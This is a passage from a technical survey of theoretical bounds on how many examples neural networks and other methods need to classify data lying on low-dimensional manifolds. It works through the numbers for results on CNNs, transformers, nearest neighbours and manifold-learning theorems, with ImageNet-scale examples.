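The network has two parts. The first estimates η using the charts described in the previous section, and the second converts the estimate into log-odds. The log-odds become infinite as η approaches 0 or 1, so the network has to limit them to a finite range.

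*Non-asymptotic Excess Risk Bounds for Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) shows that cutting off the log-odds at ±T adds log(1 + e^(−T)) to the risk but can make the log-odds steeper than η by a factor of about e^T. With T = 4.6, which corresponds to probabilities of 1% and 99%, the added risk is 0.01 and the factor is about 100.

The maximum in the exponent comes from the theorem's formulas for the number of blocks. For accuracy ε, the first part needs about ε^(−d/s) blocks, and the second needs about 1/ε however smooth η is. Once s exceeds d, the second part is larger, so extra smoothness no longer helps and the exponent never exceeds 1/4.

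The number of channels, or parallel filters, grows with D but not as the error shrinks. The subnetwork that finds the right patch uses 6D channels, or about 900,000 for an ImageNet photograph. According to Liu and colleagues, networks in most applications have no more than 2,048 channels. The depth of each block also grows with D, because if each filter covers three neighbouring numbers, the network needs about 75,000 layers before its output can depend on every pixel.

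### The bound at the scale of ImageNet

ImageNet has about 1.2 million labelled photographs, with D = 150,528. Let d = 43, an estimate that a later section explains. The table gives the power of n in Liu and colleagues' bound, without C or the logarithms.

| Smoothness s | Power of n at 1.2 million examples | Examples needed to bring it to 0.1 | Same, with D in place of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 10^88 | 10^301,058 |
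| 10 | 0.27 | 4 × 10^10 | 10^30,108 |
| 43 | 0.03 | 10,000 | 10^7,003 |

Replacing the ambient dimension D with the intrinsic dimension d removes hundreds of thousands of digits from the required number of examples. But for s = 1, which the theorem allows only if p = ∞, the remaining number is still far too large. It depends mainly on the ratio of d to s, so a target with 43 bounded derivatives on a 43-dimensional manifold is about as easy to learn as one with a single bounded derivative on a curve.

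Even when s = 43, the logarithmic factor makes the bound too large. At 1.2 million examples, log⁴ n is about 38,000, so the bound is about 1,200 times C. A network that always outputs zero has a logistic risk of log 2, or about 0.69, so any bound above 0.69 is useless. With C = 1, the bound falls below 0.69 only at about 10^30 examples.

The constant also depends on D. For ImageNet, D log D is about 1.8 million. When the error falls like n^(−1/4), offsetting a factor of that size takes 1.8 million to the fourth power, or about 10^25, times as many examples. For s = 1 it takes 10^550 times as many. A constant that is linear in D therefore makes the sample complexity grow like D⁴ at best.

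Also, the bound is on the logistic risk rather than the chance of error. The excess chance of error is at most √2 times the square root of the excess logistic risk, so guaranteeing an excess error of at most 0.1 this way requires an excess logistic risk of at most 0.005. For s = 1, this raises the number of examples required from 10^88 to about 10^202.

The theorem explains how the rate of learning can be independent of the number of pixels, but not why 1.2 million photographs are enough in practice.

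Part of the gap comes from the proof. *Classification with Deep Neural Networks and Logistic Loss* (2023) shows that on the full cube the best possible rate for the logistic risk is n^(−s/(s+D)), up to logarithms, and that networks achieve it. If the same rate holds on manifolds with d in place of D, Liu and colleagues' exponent is half the best possible one whenever s is at most d. For s = 1, the number of examples needed to bring the power of n down to 0.1 would fall from 10^88 to 10^44, which is still far too many.

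### Ambiguous labels and the choice of loss

The theorem of Liu and colleagues allows labels to be ambiguous anywhere. But a classifier only has to determine whether the probability is above or below one half, and for most photographs this is clear. The Tsybakov noise condition formalises this by requiring that, for small t, the share of inputs with |2η(x) − 1| ≤ t is at most a constant times t^κ. The noise exponent κ is 0 if nothing is assumed. It is 1 if, for instance, the probability of "heart" rises steadily across the boundary and the examples are spread evenly. It is infinite if the probability always stays at least a fixed distance from one half.

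If an estimate is within e of the true probability η everywhere, it can give the wrong answer only on inputs where |2η − 1| is at most 2e. These inputs make up at most about (2e)^κ of the data, so the excess error is of order e^(κ+1) instead of e. With e = 0.05 and κ = 1, the excess error is about 0.01 instead of 0.1.

The loss function also matters. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y f(x)), and the function that minimises its expected value is the best label, 1 or −1. A network trained with the logistic loss has to learn the exact probability of each label, which is more than it needs to choose one.

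Kim, Ohn and Kim (2019), in *Fast convergence rates of deep neural networks for classification*, analysed the hinge loss on the full cube in three settings:

- If η has smoothness s, the excess error is of order n^(−s(κ+1)/(s(κ+2)+D)), up to logarithms, which is the best possible.
- If only the boundary between the classes is smooth, their rate is slower than the best possible one. Meyer (2022), in *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Networks in a Classification Setting*, later reached the optimal rate up to a logarithmic factor.
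- If examples are also rare near a smooth boundary, the rate improves further. When there are none within a fixed distance of the boundary, the exponent is (κ+1)/(κ+2), which contains neither D nor the smoothness.

In the last case, the exponent doesn't depend on D, even without a manifold assumption. But the network still has to separate the classes throughout the D-dimensional cube, and the number of balls as wide as the gap between classes needed to cover that cube is exponential in D. A manifold assumption can therefore still make the constant much smaller.

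Other theorems obtain a smaller exponent by restricting the target. *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Zhang, Shi and Zhou, 2025) assumes that η is a sequence of simple steps, each computing either a maximum or a smooth function of at most d* variables. For s ≥ 1, networks trained with the hinge loss achieve the first rate above with d* in place of D, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do better.

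With d* = 4, s = 2 and a million examples, this rate is 0.03 for κ = 0, 0.004 for κ = 1 and one in a million for κ = ∞. In the last case, the network's width and depth don't need to grow with n, because a fixed accuracy is enough to put every estimate on the right side of one half. The constants may still depend on D.

The logistic loss has a weaker guarantee in their comparison. For κ = 0, its exponent for the excess error is s/(2s+2d*), against s/(2s+d*) for the hinge loss, or 0.1 against 0.03 in the example. The noise condition barely improves the excess logistic risk itself. But Kim and colleagues found that the logistic loss also gives fast rates when most probabilities are close to 0 or 1, a plausible condition for photographs that people recognise easily.

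*Minimax Optimal Deep Neural Network Classifiers Under Smooth Decision Boundary* (2022) similarly obtains an optimal rate that depends on an effective dimension of the boundary. *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the ambient dimension D with the dimension of the smallest representation that suffices for prediction. It also notes that bounds based on manifolds still grow linearly with D.

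None of these dimensions is the intrinsic dimension of the data. If we mix all the pixels with an invertible linear map, a target that used four pixels may depend on every coordinate. *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (2025) proves that the data's intrinsic dimension stays the same.

The hinge-loss theorems above therefore cover the full cube or special targets, not manifolds. However, an inequality in *On Excess Risk Convergence Rates of Neural Network Classifiers* by Ko, Suh and Huo (2023) allows the noise condition to be combined with the theorem of Liu and colleagues. The inequality bounds the excess error by a constant times the excess logistic risk raised to the power (κ+1)/(κ+2), and it holds for any distribution, including one on a manifold. As κ grows from 0 to infinity, the exponent for the excess error rises from half the logistic exponent to the full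 logistic exponent, but it never exceeds 1/4.

### Networks with more weights than examples

The balance at the start of this section requires fewer weights than examples, but engineers often train networks with many more weights than examples. The estimate W/n for the estimation error is then above one and therefore uninformative.

Theorists can instead limit the size of the weights. Jiao and colleagues describe a bound of order K√(L + log D)/√n on the estimation error, where L is the number of layers and K is a product of norms of each layer's weights. The width doesn't appear, and the ambient dimension D appears only inside a logarithm. For ImageNet, √(log D) is about 3.5.

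But D reappears in the approximation error. On the full cube, the approximation bound requires K to be about ε^(−(D+1)/s) to approximate a target to within ε, so the weights must be very large. *The Exploration of Error Bounds in Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) starts from a bound of the same form and replaces D with d for data on a manifold. It assumes that a linear map gives coordinates to each patch and that there are far fewer patches than coordinates. The second assumption is restrictive because the number of patches can grow like V/τ^d.

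*Nonparametric Classification on Low Dimensional Manifolds using Overparameterized Convolutional Residual Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies classification on a manifold, using networks in which each residual block adds up several parallel paths. It allows any number of blocks but limits the sum of the squared weights. In practice, engineers limit this sum with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

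The proof separates paths with large weights from paths with small ones. Removing all the paths with small weights barely changes the output. The limit on the total weight allows only a few paths with large weights, so the complexity of the class depends on these few and not on the number of paths in the network.

When the log-odds have Besov smoothness s, the exponent of the excess logistic risk approaches s/(2s+d) as the blocks get deeper. This exponent is better than that of Liu and colleagues, and it keeps improving with s even when s exceeds d. The theorem concerns the global minimiser of the training loss.

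Zhang and colleagues describe the rate as close to optimal, but their lower bound is for a general Lipschitz loss, meaning one that changes at most in proportion to the change in the network's output. For the logistic loss, the result on the full cube has the larger exponent s/(s+D), so a faster rate on manifolds is probably possible.

They also describe the dependence on D as polynomial. The bound divides n by approximately w³L³, where w is the width and L the depth of each block. With small filters, both are at least of order D, so the bound starts to fall only when n is well above D^6, which is about 5 × 10^21 examples for the heart pictures and 10^31 for ImageNet. Filters that cover the whole image reduce the depth, but a factor of at least D³ remains, or about 3 × 10^15 for ImageNet.

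The next table compares the main classification rates for a million examples, when the dimension in the exponent is 4 and s = 2. It omits constants and logarithms, and the two kinds of risk are not directly comparable.

| Result | Dimension in the exponent | Risk | Exponent | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Manifold, d | Logistic | s/(2s + 2 max(s, d)) | 0.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, deep blocks | Manifold, d | Logistic | s/(2s + d) | 0.03 |
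| *Classification with Deep Neural Networks and Logistic Loss* | Full cube, D | Logistic | s/(s + D) | 0.01 |
| Kim and colleagues, κ = 1 | Full cube, D | Error | 2s/(3s + D) | 0.004 |
| Zhang, Shi and Zhou, κ = 1 | Variables per step, d* | Error | 2s/(3s + d*) | 0.004 |

All of these results are for two classes, while ImageNet has 1,000. Zhang, Shi and Zhou cite a theorem for several classes on the full cube in which the number of classes is raised to the power (s+3D)/(s+D). When D is large, this exponent is close to 3, so 1,000 classes contribute a factor of about a billion.

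### Transformers

Recent theorems about transformers, the type of network behind current language models, mostly concern in-context learning. In this setting, the model receives a few labelled examples as part of its input and labels a new, unlabelled one without changing its weights.

*In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025) bounds the risk of transformers that estimate class probabilities through in-context learning. The exponent in the bound contains the ambient dimension of the input, and the paper leaves the extension to manifolds for future work. It mentions a 2024 result by Havrilla and Liao for transformers on manifolds, but that result covers regression rather than classification.

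A year later, *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) obtained a bound that depends on the intrinsic dimension d. The ambient dimension D enters the analysis because k examples represent the whole distribution of a task, and the gap between the examples and the distribution typically shrinks like k^(−1/D). If the distribution of almost every task lies on the same compact manifold of dimension d > 2, the rate depends on d instead. For d = 1 the rate is k^(−1/2), and for d = 2 it is k^(−1/2) log k.

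For a manifold with d = 43, k^(−1/43) is still 0.9 at k = 100, so the bound gives little information about prompts with a hundred examples.

### Methods that are not networks

Nearest-neighbour regression also has a rate with d in place of D in the exponent. It estimates the value at a new point by averaging the values at the k closest examples. On a d-dimensional manifold, these neighbours lie within a distance of about (k/n)^(1/d). For a target with s = 1, the squared error from using neighbours instead of the point itself is about (k/n)^(2/d), and the squared error from noise is about 1/k. The two are equal at k = n^(2/(2+d)), which gives the optimal rate n^(−2/(2+d)).

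With a million examples and d = 4, the method uses 100 neighbours and has a squared error of 0.01. It needs no charts, and D affects only the time needed to compute distances.

Chen and colleagues credit this result to Kpotufe and list several others. Bickel and Li proved in 2007 that local linear regression, which fits a linear function to nearby examples, achieves the optimal rate for s = 2. Kernel regression, which averages examples with weights that fall with distance, achieves the optimal rate for s up to 1.

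Support vector machines are classifiers that compare inputs using a fixed similarity function, or kernel. Hamm and Steinwart showed in *Adaptive Learning Rates for Support Vector Machines* (2020) that the learning rates of these classifiers adapt to the Minkowski dimension of the data. They also tracked the constant in the covering number, since it affects the constants in the rates. *On the Intrinsic Dimensions of Data in Kernel Learning* (2026) bounds the excess risk of a related method, kernel ridge regression, using a second notion of dimension that depends on both the kernel and the data. The paper notes that there is not yet a general theory of algorithms that adapt to intrinsic dimension.

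Simple classifiers also adapt to the intrinsic dimension d. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) analyses a majority vote among all examples within a distance r along the manifold, when a fixed share of the labels is wrong. Each vote needs about log n examples, so r must be about (log n/n)^(1/d). Mistakes then occur mostly within r of the boundary, so the excess error is about n^(−1/d) times a measure of how much of the data lies near the boundary, up to logarithmic factors.

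*Near-Exponential Convergence Rates for kNN Classification based on Boltzmann Margin* (2026) proves much faster convergence rates for nearest neighbours under its own condition on ambiguous labels. It also requires every ball of radius r to contain at least a fraction c·r^d of the data, for some constant c, so that no region is nearly empty.

Nearest neighbours can also be used to check another classifier's predictions. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) remove the examples in sparse regions, then score each prediction by comparing the input's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. If the density is bounded below and the reach is positive, the error in estimating a class's dense region falls at a rate that depends on the intrinsic dimension d, not the ambient dimension D. In their experiments, however, the score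 worked less well on high-dimensional inputs than on low- and medium-dimensional ones.

So low intrinsic dimension alone doesn't explain why networks classify photographs better than these methods. Ko and colleagues make a similar point about smooth targets in general, for which local polynomials and support vector machines are also optimal. They therefore study a different class of targets, for which networks have a rate that doesn't depend on dimension. Its exponent is (κ+1)/(3(κ+2)), between 1/6 and 1/3, and no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

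Any provable advantage of networks has to come from other properties of the target. One is smoothness that varies from place to place. Zhang and colleagues note that kernel ridge regression converges more slowly than the best possible rate on Besov spaces, because a fixed kernel cannot adjust to rough and smooth regions separately. This also applies to the neural tangent kernel, the fixed similarity function that describes very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. Another such property is discontinuity. Kim and colleagues cite results that networks are optimal for estimating certain functions with jumps, while no method whose estimate is linear in the observed values, including kernel ridge regression, is optimal.

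## Manifold-learning theorems: how many samples reveal the shape and the class boundary

The bounds in the previous two sections keep D in a constant or an extra term, partly because the networks take D coordinates as input. Manifold-learning theorems do not involve a network. They concern how many random points are enough to determine a manifold's shape or locate the boundary between two classes on it, and several do not contain D. However, they need explicit assumptions about the manifold's reach and how evenly the points cover it.

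### Recovering the shape

The best-known of these theorems is in *Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples* (Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger, 2008), which first appeared as a report in 2004. Homology describes a shape by its pieces and holes, which the Betti numbers count. β₀ is the number of connected pieces, β₁ the number of independent loops that cannot shrink to a point, and β₂ the number of enclosed voids. A circle has β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 1, and the surface of a sphere has β₀ = 1, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1.

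The method puts a ball of radius r around every sample and computes the Betti numbers of the union of the balls. Suppose the manifold has dimension d, volume V, reach τ and no edges, the samples are uniform, and r is less than τ/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the union then has the same homology as the manifold if the number of samples n satisfies

n > λ₁ (log λ₂ + log(1/δ)).

Writing vol(r) for the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius r, the two constants are

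λ₁ = V / (cos^d θ₁ × vol(r/4)), with θ₁ = arcsin(r/(8τ)), and

λ₂ = V / (cos^d θ₂ × vol(r/8)), with θ₂ = arcsin(r/(16τ)).

Each term comes from a step in the proof:

1. Cover the manifold with small balls of radius r/4. At most λ₂ of them are needed.
2. Each small ball contains at least a share 1/λ₁ of the manifold's volume, so a uniform sample lands in it with at least that probability. The cosines allow for curvature, and are close to 1 when r is small compared with τ.
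3. The probability that all n samples miss a given small ball is at most e^(−n/λ₁), so the probability that they miss any of them is at most λ₂ e^(−n/λ₁). Setting this equal to δ gives the bound.
4. If every small ball contains a sample, every point of the manifold is within r/2 of one. Because r is less than τ/2, the union of the larger balls can then shrink continuously onto the manifold without opening or closing any holes.

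The balls in the union are D-dimensional, but only their centres have to cover the manifold, so the number of samples needed does not depend on D. A circle needs the same number of samples in a plane as in 4,096-dimensional space. D affects only the computation needed to check which balls overlap.

For a unit circle with r = 0.25 and δ = 0.01, λ₁ is about 50.3 and λ₂ about 100.5, so the bound is 50.3 × (4.61 + 4.61), or 464 points. For a unit sphere, λ₁ is about 1,025 and λ₂ about 4,097, which gives 13,247 points. On the circle, 26 evenly spaced points would be enough. The bound is higher because random samples are uneven and the proof is not tight.

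### Reach and uneven sampling

If the reach τ halves, the radius r must usually halve too, because r has to stay below τ/2. In the next table, the volume stays fixed while both halve. For example, a racetrack-shaped curve, with two straight sides and tighter bends, can have the same length as the unit circle but half the reach.

| Volume equal to that of | d | Reach 1, r = 0.25 | Reach 0.5, r = 0.125 |
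|---|---|---|---|
| Unit circle | 1 | 464 | 997 |
| Unit sphere | 2 | 13,247 | 58,669 |
| Four-dimensional unit sphere | 4 | 7 million | 128 million |
| Ten-dimensional unit sphere | 10 | 4 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^17 |

With r proportional to the reach τ, the sample count is of order V/τ^d, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on d, so halving the reach multiplies the count by slightly more than 2^d. The number of patches in the chart-based networks has the same form, so here too the ambient dimension D can affect the count indirectly, through V or τ. A lower bound on the reach alone doesn't limit the count, because the manifold can have a huge volume, as a later section discusses.

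The samples need not be uniform. A lower bound on the density is enough, because the third step of the proof uses only a minimum probability for each small ball. If the density is at least one tenth of the uniform density everywhere, λ₁ grows by a factor of ten, and the circle needs 4,635 points instead of 464.

An upper bound such as ρmax doesn't help here, because it allows regions with no samples. For example, samples from the unit circle might never fall on an arc of length 0.6. The ends of that arc are about 0.59 apart in a straight line, so balls of radius 0.25 around the samples can't bridge the gap. The union of the balls then has no loop, however many samples we collect. This wouldn't affect a classifier, since it never has to label an input from the missing arc.

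*Minimax Rates for Homology Inference* (2011) extends the theorem to several kinds of noise. It shows that a cleaning step can make the method work even when some samples are far from the manifold.

### Smooth class boundaries

To classify, we need to know where the classes meet, and we usually can't work that out from the shape of the manifold. Narayanan and Niyogi (2009), in *On the sample complexity of learning smooth cuts on a manifold*, studied two classes separated by a smooth boundary. On a d-dimensional manifold the boundary has dimension d − 1, so on a surface it consists of curves.

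The manifold has reach τ and the class boundary has reach κ. (Narayanan and Niyogi swap these two letters, and this κ is unrelated to the noise exponent in the previous section.) As before, the density of examples is at most ρmax. The labels contain no noise.

Let w = min(τ/4, κ/4, 1) × ε/(2ρmax), and let N be the packing number, the largest number of separate balls of radius w/2 that fit on the manifold, with distances measured along it. The number of examples that suffices is

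C × (log(1/δ) + N d log(dρmax/ε)) / ε²,

where C is a universal constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that has a boundary of reach at least κ and labels all the examples correctly then has an error of at most ε. The bound contains d, τ, κ and ρmax but not D. It also contains the volume, since N is of order V/w^d.

For two classes on a unit sphere, with κ = 0.5, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and uniform sampling, w is 0.00625, and at most about 410,000 discs of radius w/2 fit on the sphere. The bound is then about 245 million examples times C. If the density can reach ten times the uniform density, w is ten times smaller, and the bound rises to more than 40 billion. If d were 10 instead of 2, the same change in density would multiply N by 10^10.

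The proof counts how many ways the permitted boundaries can label a random set of examples. If the logarithm of the expected number of labelings is small compared with the number of examples, a theorem by Vladimir Vapnik guarantees that a classifier's error on the examples is close to its true error.

To bound the count, Narayanan and Niyogi cut the manifold into N pieces of radius at most w, where w is small enough that both the manifold and the class boundary are nearly flat on each piece. They project each piece onto its tangent space, where the boundary lies inside a thin slab between two parallel planes. Labels outside the slab are determined, but the proof allows every labeling of the k examples inside it, which contributes a factor of 2^k. The density bound ensures that k is usually small.

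About d numbers describe the slab's position and direction, so the logarithm of the number of slabs to consider is about d log(dρmax/ε) per piece. This explains that factor in the bound. The number of labelings of the whole sample is at most the product of the numbers of labelings of the pieces, so its logarithm is at most about N d log(dρmax/ε), plus a small fraction of the number of examples.

A lower bound shows that some dependence on the packing number is unavoidable. If all the data lie in many small caps of radius κ on a sphere, at least 2κ apart, a permitted boundary can give each cap either label, independently of the others. With 1,000 caps and fewer than 900 examples, more than 100 caps contain no example. A classifier can then fit every example and still be wrong on a tenth of the data.

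However, the caps have a fixed size, while the pieces in the upper bound shrink with ε. The upper bound grows like ε^(−(d+2)), and the lower bound does not show that such fast growth is necessary.

The density bound ρmax is also essential. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. If 1,000 points lie close together on the equator of a unit sphere, again with κ = 0.5, a boundary that roughly follows the equator can pass just above some of them and just below the others. If the wiggles are low enough, the boundary's curvature stays within the limit, so all 2^1,000 labelings are possible. The same construction works for any number of points, so the VC dimension is infinite. No finite number of examples then suffices for every distribution, because all the data might lie on such points. With a density bound, the thin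 strip containing the wiggles holds few examples, so errors there matter little.

Recovering the homology requires a lower bound on the density of the data, because a single unsampled region can change the recovered shape. Learning the class boundary instead requires an upper bound, since otherwise too much of the data might lie where the boundary is uncertain.

Narayanan and Niyogi give no algorithm, and say they know of no way to generate arbitrary boundaries with a given reach. They also don't consider neural networks. The decision boundary of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces and usually has corners, where the reach is zero, so it is generally outside the class that the theorem covers. The theorem shows that a number of labelled samples independent of D contains enough information to locate a smooth boundary, but it is not a guarantee for a neural classifier.

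### From Betti numbers to network size

Yao, Goswami and Chen (2024), in *A Theoretical Study of Neural Network Expressive Power via Manifold Topology*, bound the number of neurons a network needs to tell two separate manifolds apart. The bound depends on the reach and on β, the sum of the Betti numbers of one class. They describe it as the first bound on network size that uses Betti numbers.

The theorem covers a family of shapes called the thickened 1-manifold family. A compact connected 1-manifold is either a line segment or a circle. Thickening a segment in all the other directions gives a solid ball, and thickening a circle gives a solid torus, the shape of a doughnut. The family contains every d-dimensional shape made by joining such pieces at their surfaces or leaving them separate, and then bending or stretching the result.

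The heart pictures belong to this family. The two position coordinates and the size each vary over an interval, and the angle varies over a circle, so they form a four-dimensional solid torus. It has one piece and one loop, so β = 2.

For every member of the family, β₂ and all higher Betti numbers are zero, because a solid ball has no holes, a solid torus has one loop, and joining them at their surfaces adds no holes of dimension two or above. The family therefore excludes a hollow sphere and the surface of a doughnut. It also excludes the set of pictures of an asymmetric three-dimensional object in every orientation, if each orientation looks different, because the orientations form a closed three-dimensional manifold with β₃ = 1. The theorem's β therefore counts only pieces and loops, although Yao and colleagues define it as a sum over holes of all dimensions below d.

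The network has three parts:

1. The first part projects the input onto a scaffold built from n samples. The scaffold consists of simplices, which are points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts.
2. The second part deforms the scaffold into a simple arrangement of balls and solid tori in d-dimensional space. It moves each sample to a new position and is linear on each simplex.
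3. The third part checks whether the result lies in one of the balls or tori that represent the first class.

For the third part, a ball of radius R is the set of points whose squared coordinates add up to at most R². A network can approximate each square with a function made of straight segments, add the results, and apply a steep step at R². This takes at most 4d²R²/ε + 2d + 2 neurons, which is 650 for a four-dimensional unit ball with ε = 0.1. With up to β shapes, each must have an error of at most ε/β, so the total number of neurons is of order d²β²/ε.

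The theorem of Niyogi and colleagues determines how many samples the scaffold needs. If we treat the volume as a constant, n is of order τ^(−d) log(1/(τδ)). The number of neurons in the whole network is then at most of order

d²β²/ε + τ^(−d²/2) log^(d/2)(1/(τδ)) + D τ^(−d) log(1/(τδ)).

The ambient dimension D appears only as a factor in the last term, which comes from the projection. The next table evaluates the three terms for D = 4,096, β = 2, τ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, with all constants set to 1.

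| Part of the network | Term | d = 4 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | d²β²/ε | 640 | 4,000 |
| Deformation | τ^(−d²/2) log^(d/2)(1/(τδ)) | 5 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^54 |
| Projection | D τ^(−d) log(1/(τδ)) | 3 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^14 |

In both cases, the topological term is negligible and nearly all the neurons in the bound come from the deformation. For d = 10, the bound gives far too many neurons to build.

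Most of this size seems to come from the method of proof. The manifolds of the two classes are disjoint, so the patch detectors from the section on approximation can also separate them. The detectors take about C × D × log D weights, where C is the number of patches. For d = 10 and the same values, with a volume of 1, this is about 3 × 10^14, close to the projection term alone. The detectors need no deformation, and Betti numbers do not appear in their bound. β also can't grow freely while the volume and reach stay fixed, because a limited number of patches can form only a limited number of pieces and holes. The theorem therefore shows how the size of one particular construction depends on topology, but not that a complicated topology requires a larger network.

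Several steps of the proof also need repair. Niyogi and colleagues' theorem is for manifolds without edges, but for d ≥ 2 every shape in the thickened family has an edge, the surface of the solid body. Near an edge, a small ball contains only about half as much of the manifold as it would in the interior, so the second step of the sampling proof fails. *Topological Inference of Manifolds with Boundary* (2018) extends the sampling theorem to manifolds with edges, so this gap can probably be closed with different constants.

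The size of the scaffold is a more serious problem for the question of D. Yao and colleagues bound the number of simplices by order n^⌈d/2⌉, where ⌈d/2⌉ is d/2 rounded up. That bound holds for n points in d-dimensional space, but the samples lie in D-dimensional space, where the general bound is n^⌈D/2⌉, which would put D back in the exponent. The true number is probably much smaller, because the samples lie near a d-dimensional set and, as Niyogi and colleagues note, two points more than 2r apart never belong to the same simplex. The proof would have to use these facts to justify the claim that D enters only as a factor.

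The proof of the count for a single ball also ignores how the steep step magnifies any error in the approximate squares. The stated result allows any continuous distribution, but no network of fixed size can separate the classes if data can lie arbitrarily close to the ball's surface on both sides. A density bound like Narayanan and Niyogi's would fix this, as would a gap between the classes, which the main theorem assumes.

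Even with these repairs, the theorem would only show that a suitable network exists, like the other approximation theorems. Its proof also relies on a deformation that nobody knows for real data.

### Estimating the manifold itself

Homology describes shape only coarsely, since a circle and a long, thin loop have the same Betti numbers. Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues (2010), in *Minimax Manifold Estimation*, studied how closely any method can locate the manifold. They measured error by the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from a point in either the estimate or the true manifold to the other.

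The manifolds have no edges and a reach above a fixed value. Points are drawn uniformly from the manifold, though a smooth density with a positive lower bound would give similar results. Noise then moves each point perpendicular to the manifold, by a distance smaller than the reach. Under these assumptions, the minimax rate is n^(−2/(2+d)), up to a logarithmic factor. D does not appear in the rate, even though the noisy data fill a D-dimensional region around the manifold.

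The exponent comes from the largest bump in the manifold that the samples can't reveal. A patch of width h can rise by about h² without bending too sharply. The noise fills a tube with a sharp edge, so raising the patch moves a fraction of about h² of its samples outside the old tube. The patch receives about nh^d samples, so about nh^d × h² of them fall outside, and the bump is undetectable when that number is below about one. The largest undetectable bump therefore has a width of about h = n^(−1/(2+d)), which leaves an error of about h² = n^(−2/(2+d)).

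With a million samples and d = 4, the rate n^(−2/(2+d)) is 0.01. Genovese and colleagues prove this rate with an estimator that they call impractical. They also give a simpler estimator that doesn't require knowing d or the manifold's smoothness. Its guaranteed rate, up to a constant, is (log n/n)^(1/D), which is 0.997 for a million samples and D = 4,096. The guarantee for the simpler estimator therefore depends on D, although the best possible rate does not. They also warn that the rates are quite different for other kinds of noise. A later section describes experiments that test the n^(−2/(2+d)) rate.

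A single missed region can make the Hausdorff distance large. Narayanan and Mitter, in *Sample complexity of testing the manifold hypothesis*, instead measure the average squared distance from the data to the fitted manifold. They choose the manifold that best fits the samples among those with at most a given dimension and volume and at least a given reach. The number of samples needed to come within ε of the best possible fit is again independent of D, but it grows exponentially with d and nearly linearly with the volume.

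This theorem assumes only that the data lie in a ball of radius 1. It needs no assumption about the density, because a region with few samples adds little to the average, so missing it does little harm. It also doesn't assume that the data lie on a manifold, so one can use it to test the manifold hypothesis by checking whether any manifold within the given limits fits well. *Testing the manifold hypothesis* (2013) also aims for a number of samples that depends only on intrinsic dimension, volume and reach.

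To remove the dependence on D, the proof first replaces each manifold with k points spread over it. The squared distance from an input to the nearest point is then a quadratic term plus the smallest of k linear functions. A direct measure of these functions' flexibility would grow with D, so Narayanan and Mitter project the data at random to log(k)/ε² dimensions, up to smaller factors, and measure flexibility there. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the projection preserves every separation wide enough to matter.

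They also prove that, for a fixed error, every method needs a number of samples that grows at least exponentially in d and linearly in the volume. This lower bound would matter for classification only if a classifier had to find the manifold first.

### Classifying without recovering the manifold

Knowing the manifold is most useful when each class forms its own separate piece. The samples in Niyogi and colleagues' theorem need no labels, so unlabelled pictures could reveal that hearts and ellipses form two pieces. One labelled picture from each piece would then be enough to classify the rest. Sample complexity, as defined earlier, counts only labelled examples, so it could be as low as two, even if finding the pieces takes millions of unlabelled pictures. When the classes touch, the shape of the manifold does not reveal the boundary between them, and many labels are still necessary.

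Classification is also possible without knowing the shape. An example is the local majority vote in *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations*, from November 2026, whose rate appeared in the previous section. The full bound applies to any sufficiently small radius r. Suppose that every ball of radius r contains at least a share a × r^d of the data, and that at most a share Ar + Lr² lies within r of the class boundary. If each label is wrong with probability q < 1/2, the expected error is at most

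Ar + Lr² + exp(−c a n r^d), where c = 1 − exp(−(1 − 2q)²/2).

The first two terms allow for mistakes near the boundary, and the last for balls with too few correctly labelled examples.

For a unit circle divided into two equal arcs, with uniform sampling and 10% wrong labels, A is 2/π, L is 0 and a is 1/π. With 464 examples, enough to recover the circle's shape, the best r is about 0.1 and the bound on the error is 8%. With 100 examples, the bound is 26%. Having fewer examples raises the error gradually, whereas a single gap in the samples can change the homology.

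The vote in this version uses distances along the manifold, so computing it requires some knowledge of the manifold. A second theorem uses straight-line distances, which can be computed without that knowledge. The fraction of the data in a ball of radius r still shrinks like r^d when the data lie on a d-dimensional manifold, so the rate still depends on d and not D. The second theorem also allows some regions to be too thinly sampled. If those regions contain 1% of the data, the bound rises by at most one percentage point.

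Reach now matters only where it affects the labels. If the two ends of a horseshoe nearly meet and belong to the same class, a ball that covers both ends gives the right label, although the union of balls would have a false loop. If the ends belong to different classes, r must be smaller than the gap, or the vote will mix their labels.

The two tasks also need balls of different sizes. Recovering the homology requires balls smaller than the reach, regardless of how accurate the classifier must be. To reach an error of ε, the local vote needs balls of radius about ε/A, so the number of examples grows like (A/ε)^d. A rough classifier may therefore need far fewer examples than recovering the shape does, and a very accurate one may need far more. The exponent d is lower than the d + 2 in Narayanan and Niyogi's bound, but the vote also requires a lower bound on the mass of every ball.

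In 2014, Kamalika Chaudhuri and Sanjoy Dasgupta removed both distance and dimension from the assumptions. *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2026) restates their condition as requiring that the average probability of a label in a ball around x differ from the probability at x by at most L × (the ball's share of the data)^α. The exponent α measures how quickly the label probability changes as the ball grows to include more of the data. The condition does not involve a manifold, its reach or its volume.

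A k-nearest-neighbour vote uses a ball containing about k/n of the data, so the label probability changes by about (k/n)^α across the ball. Choosing k to balance this change against the random error, as in nearest-neighbour regression, gives an error of n^(−α/(2α+1)) in the estimated probability.

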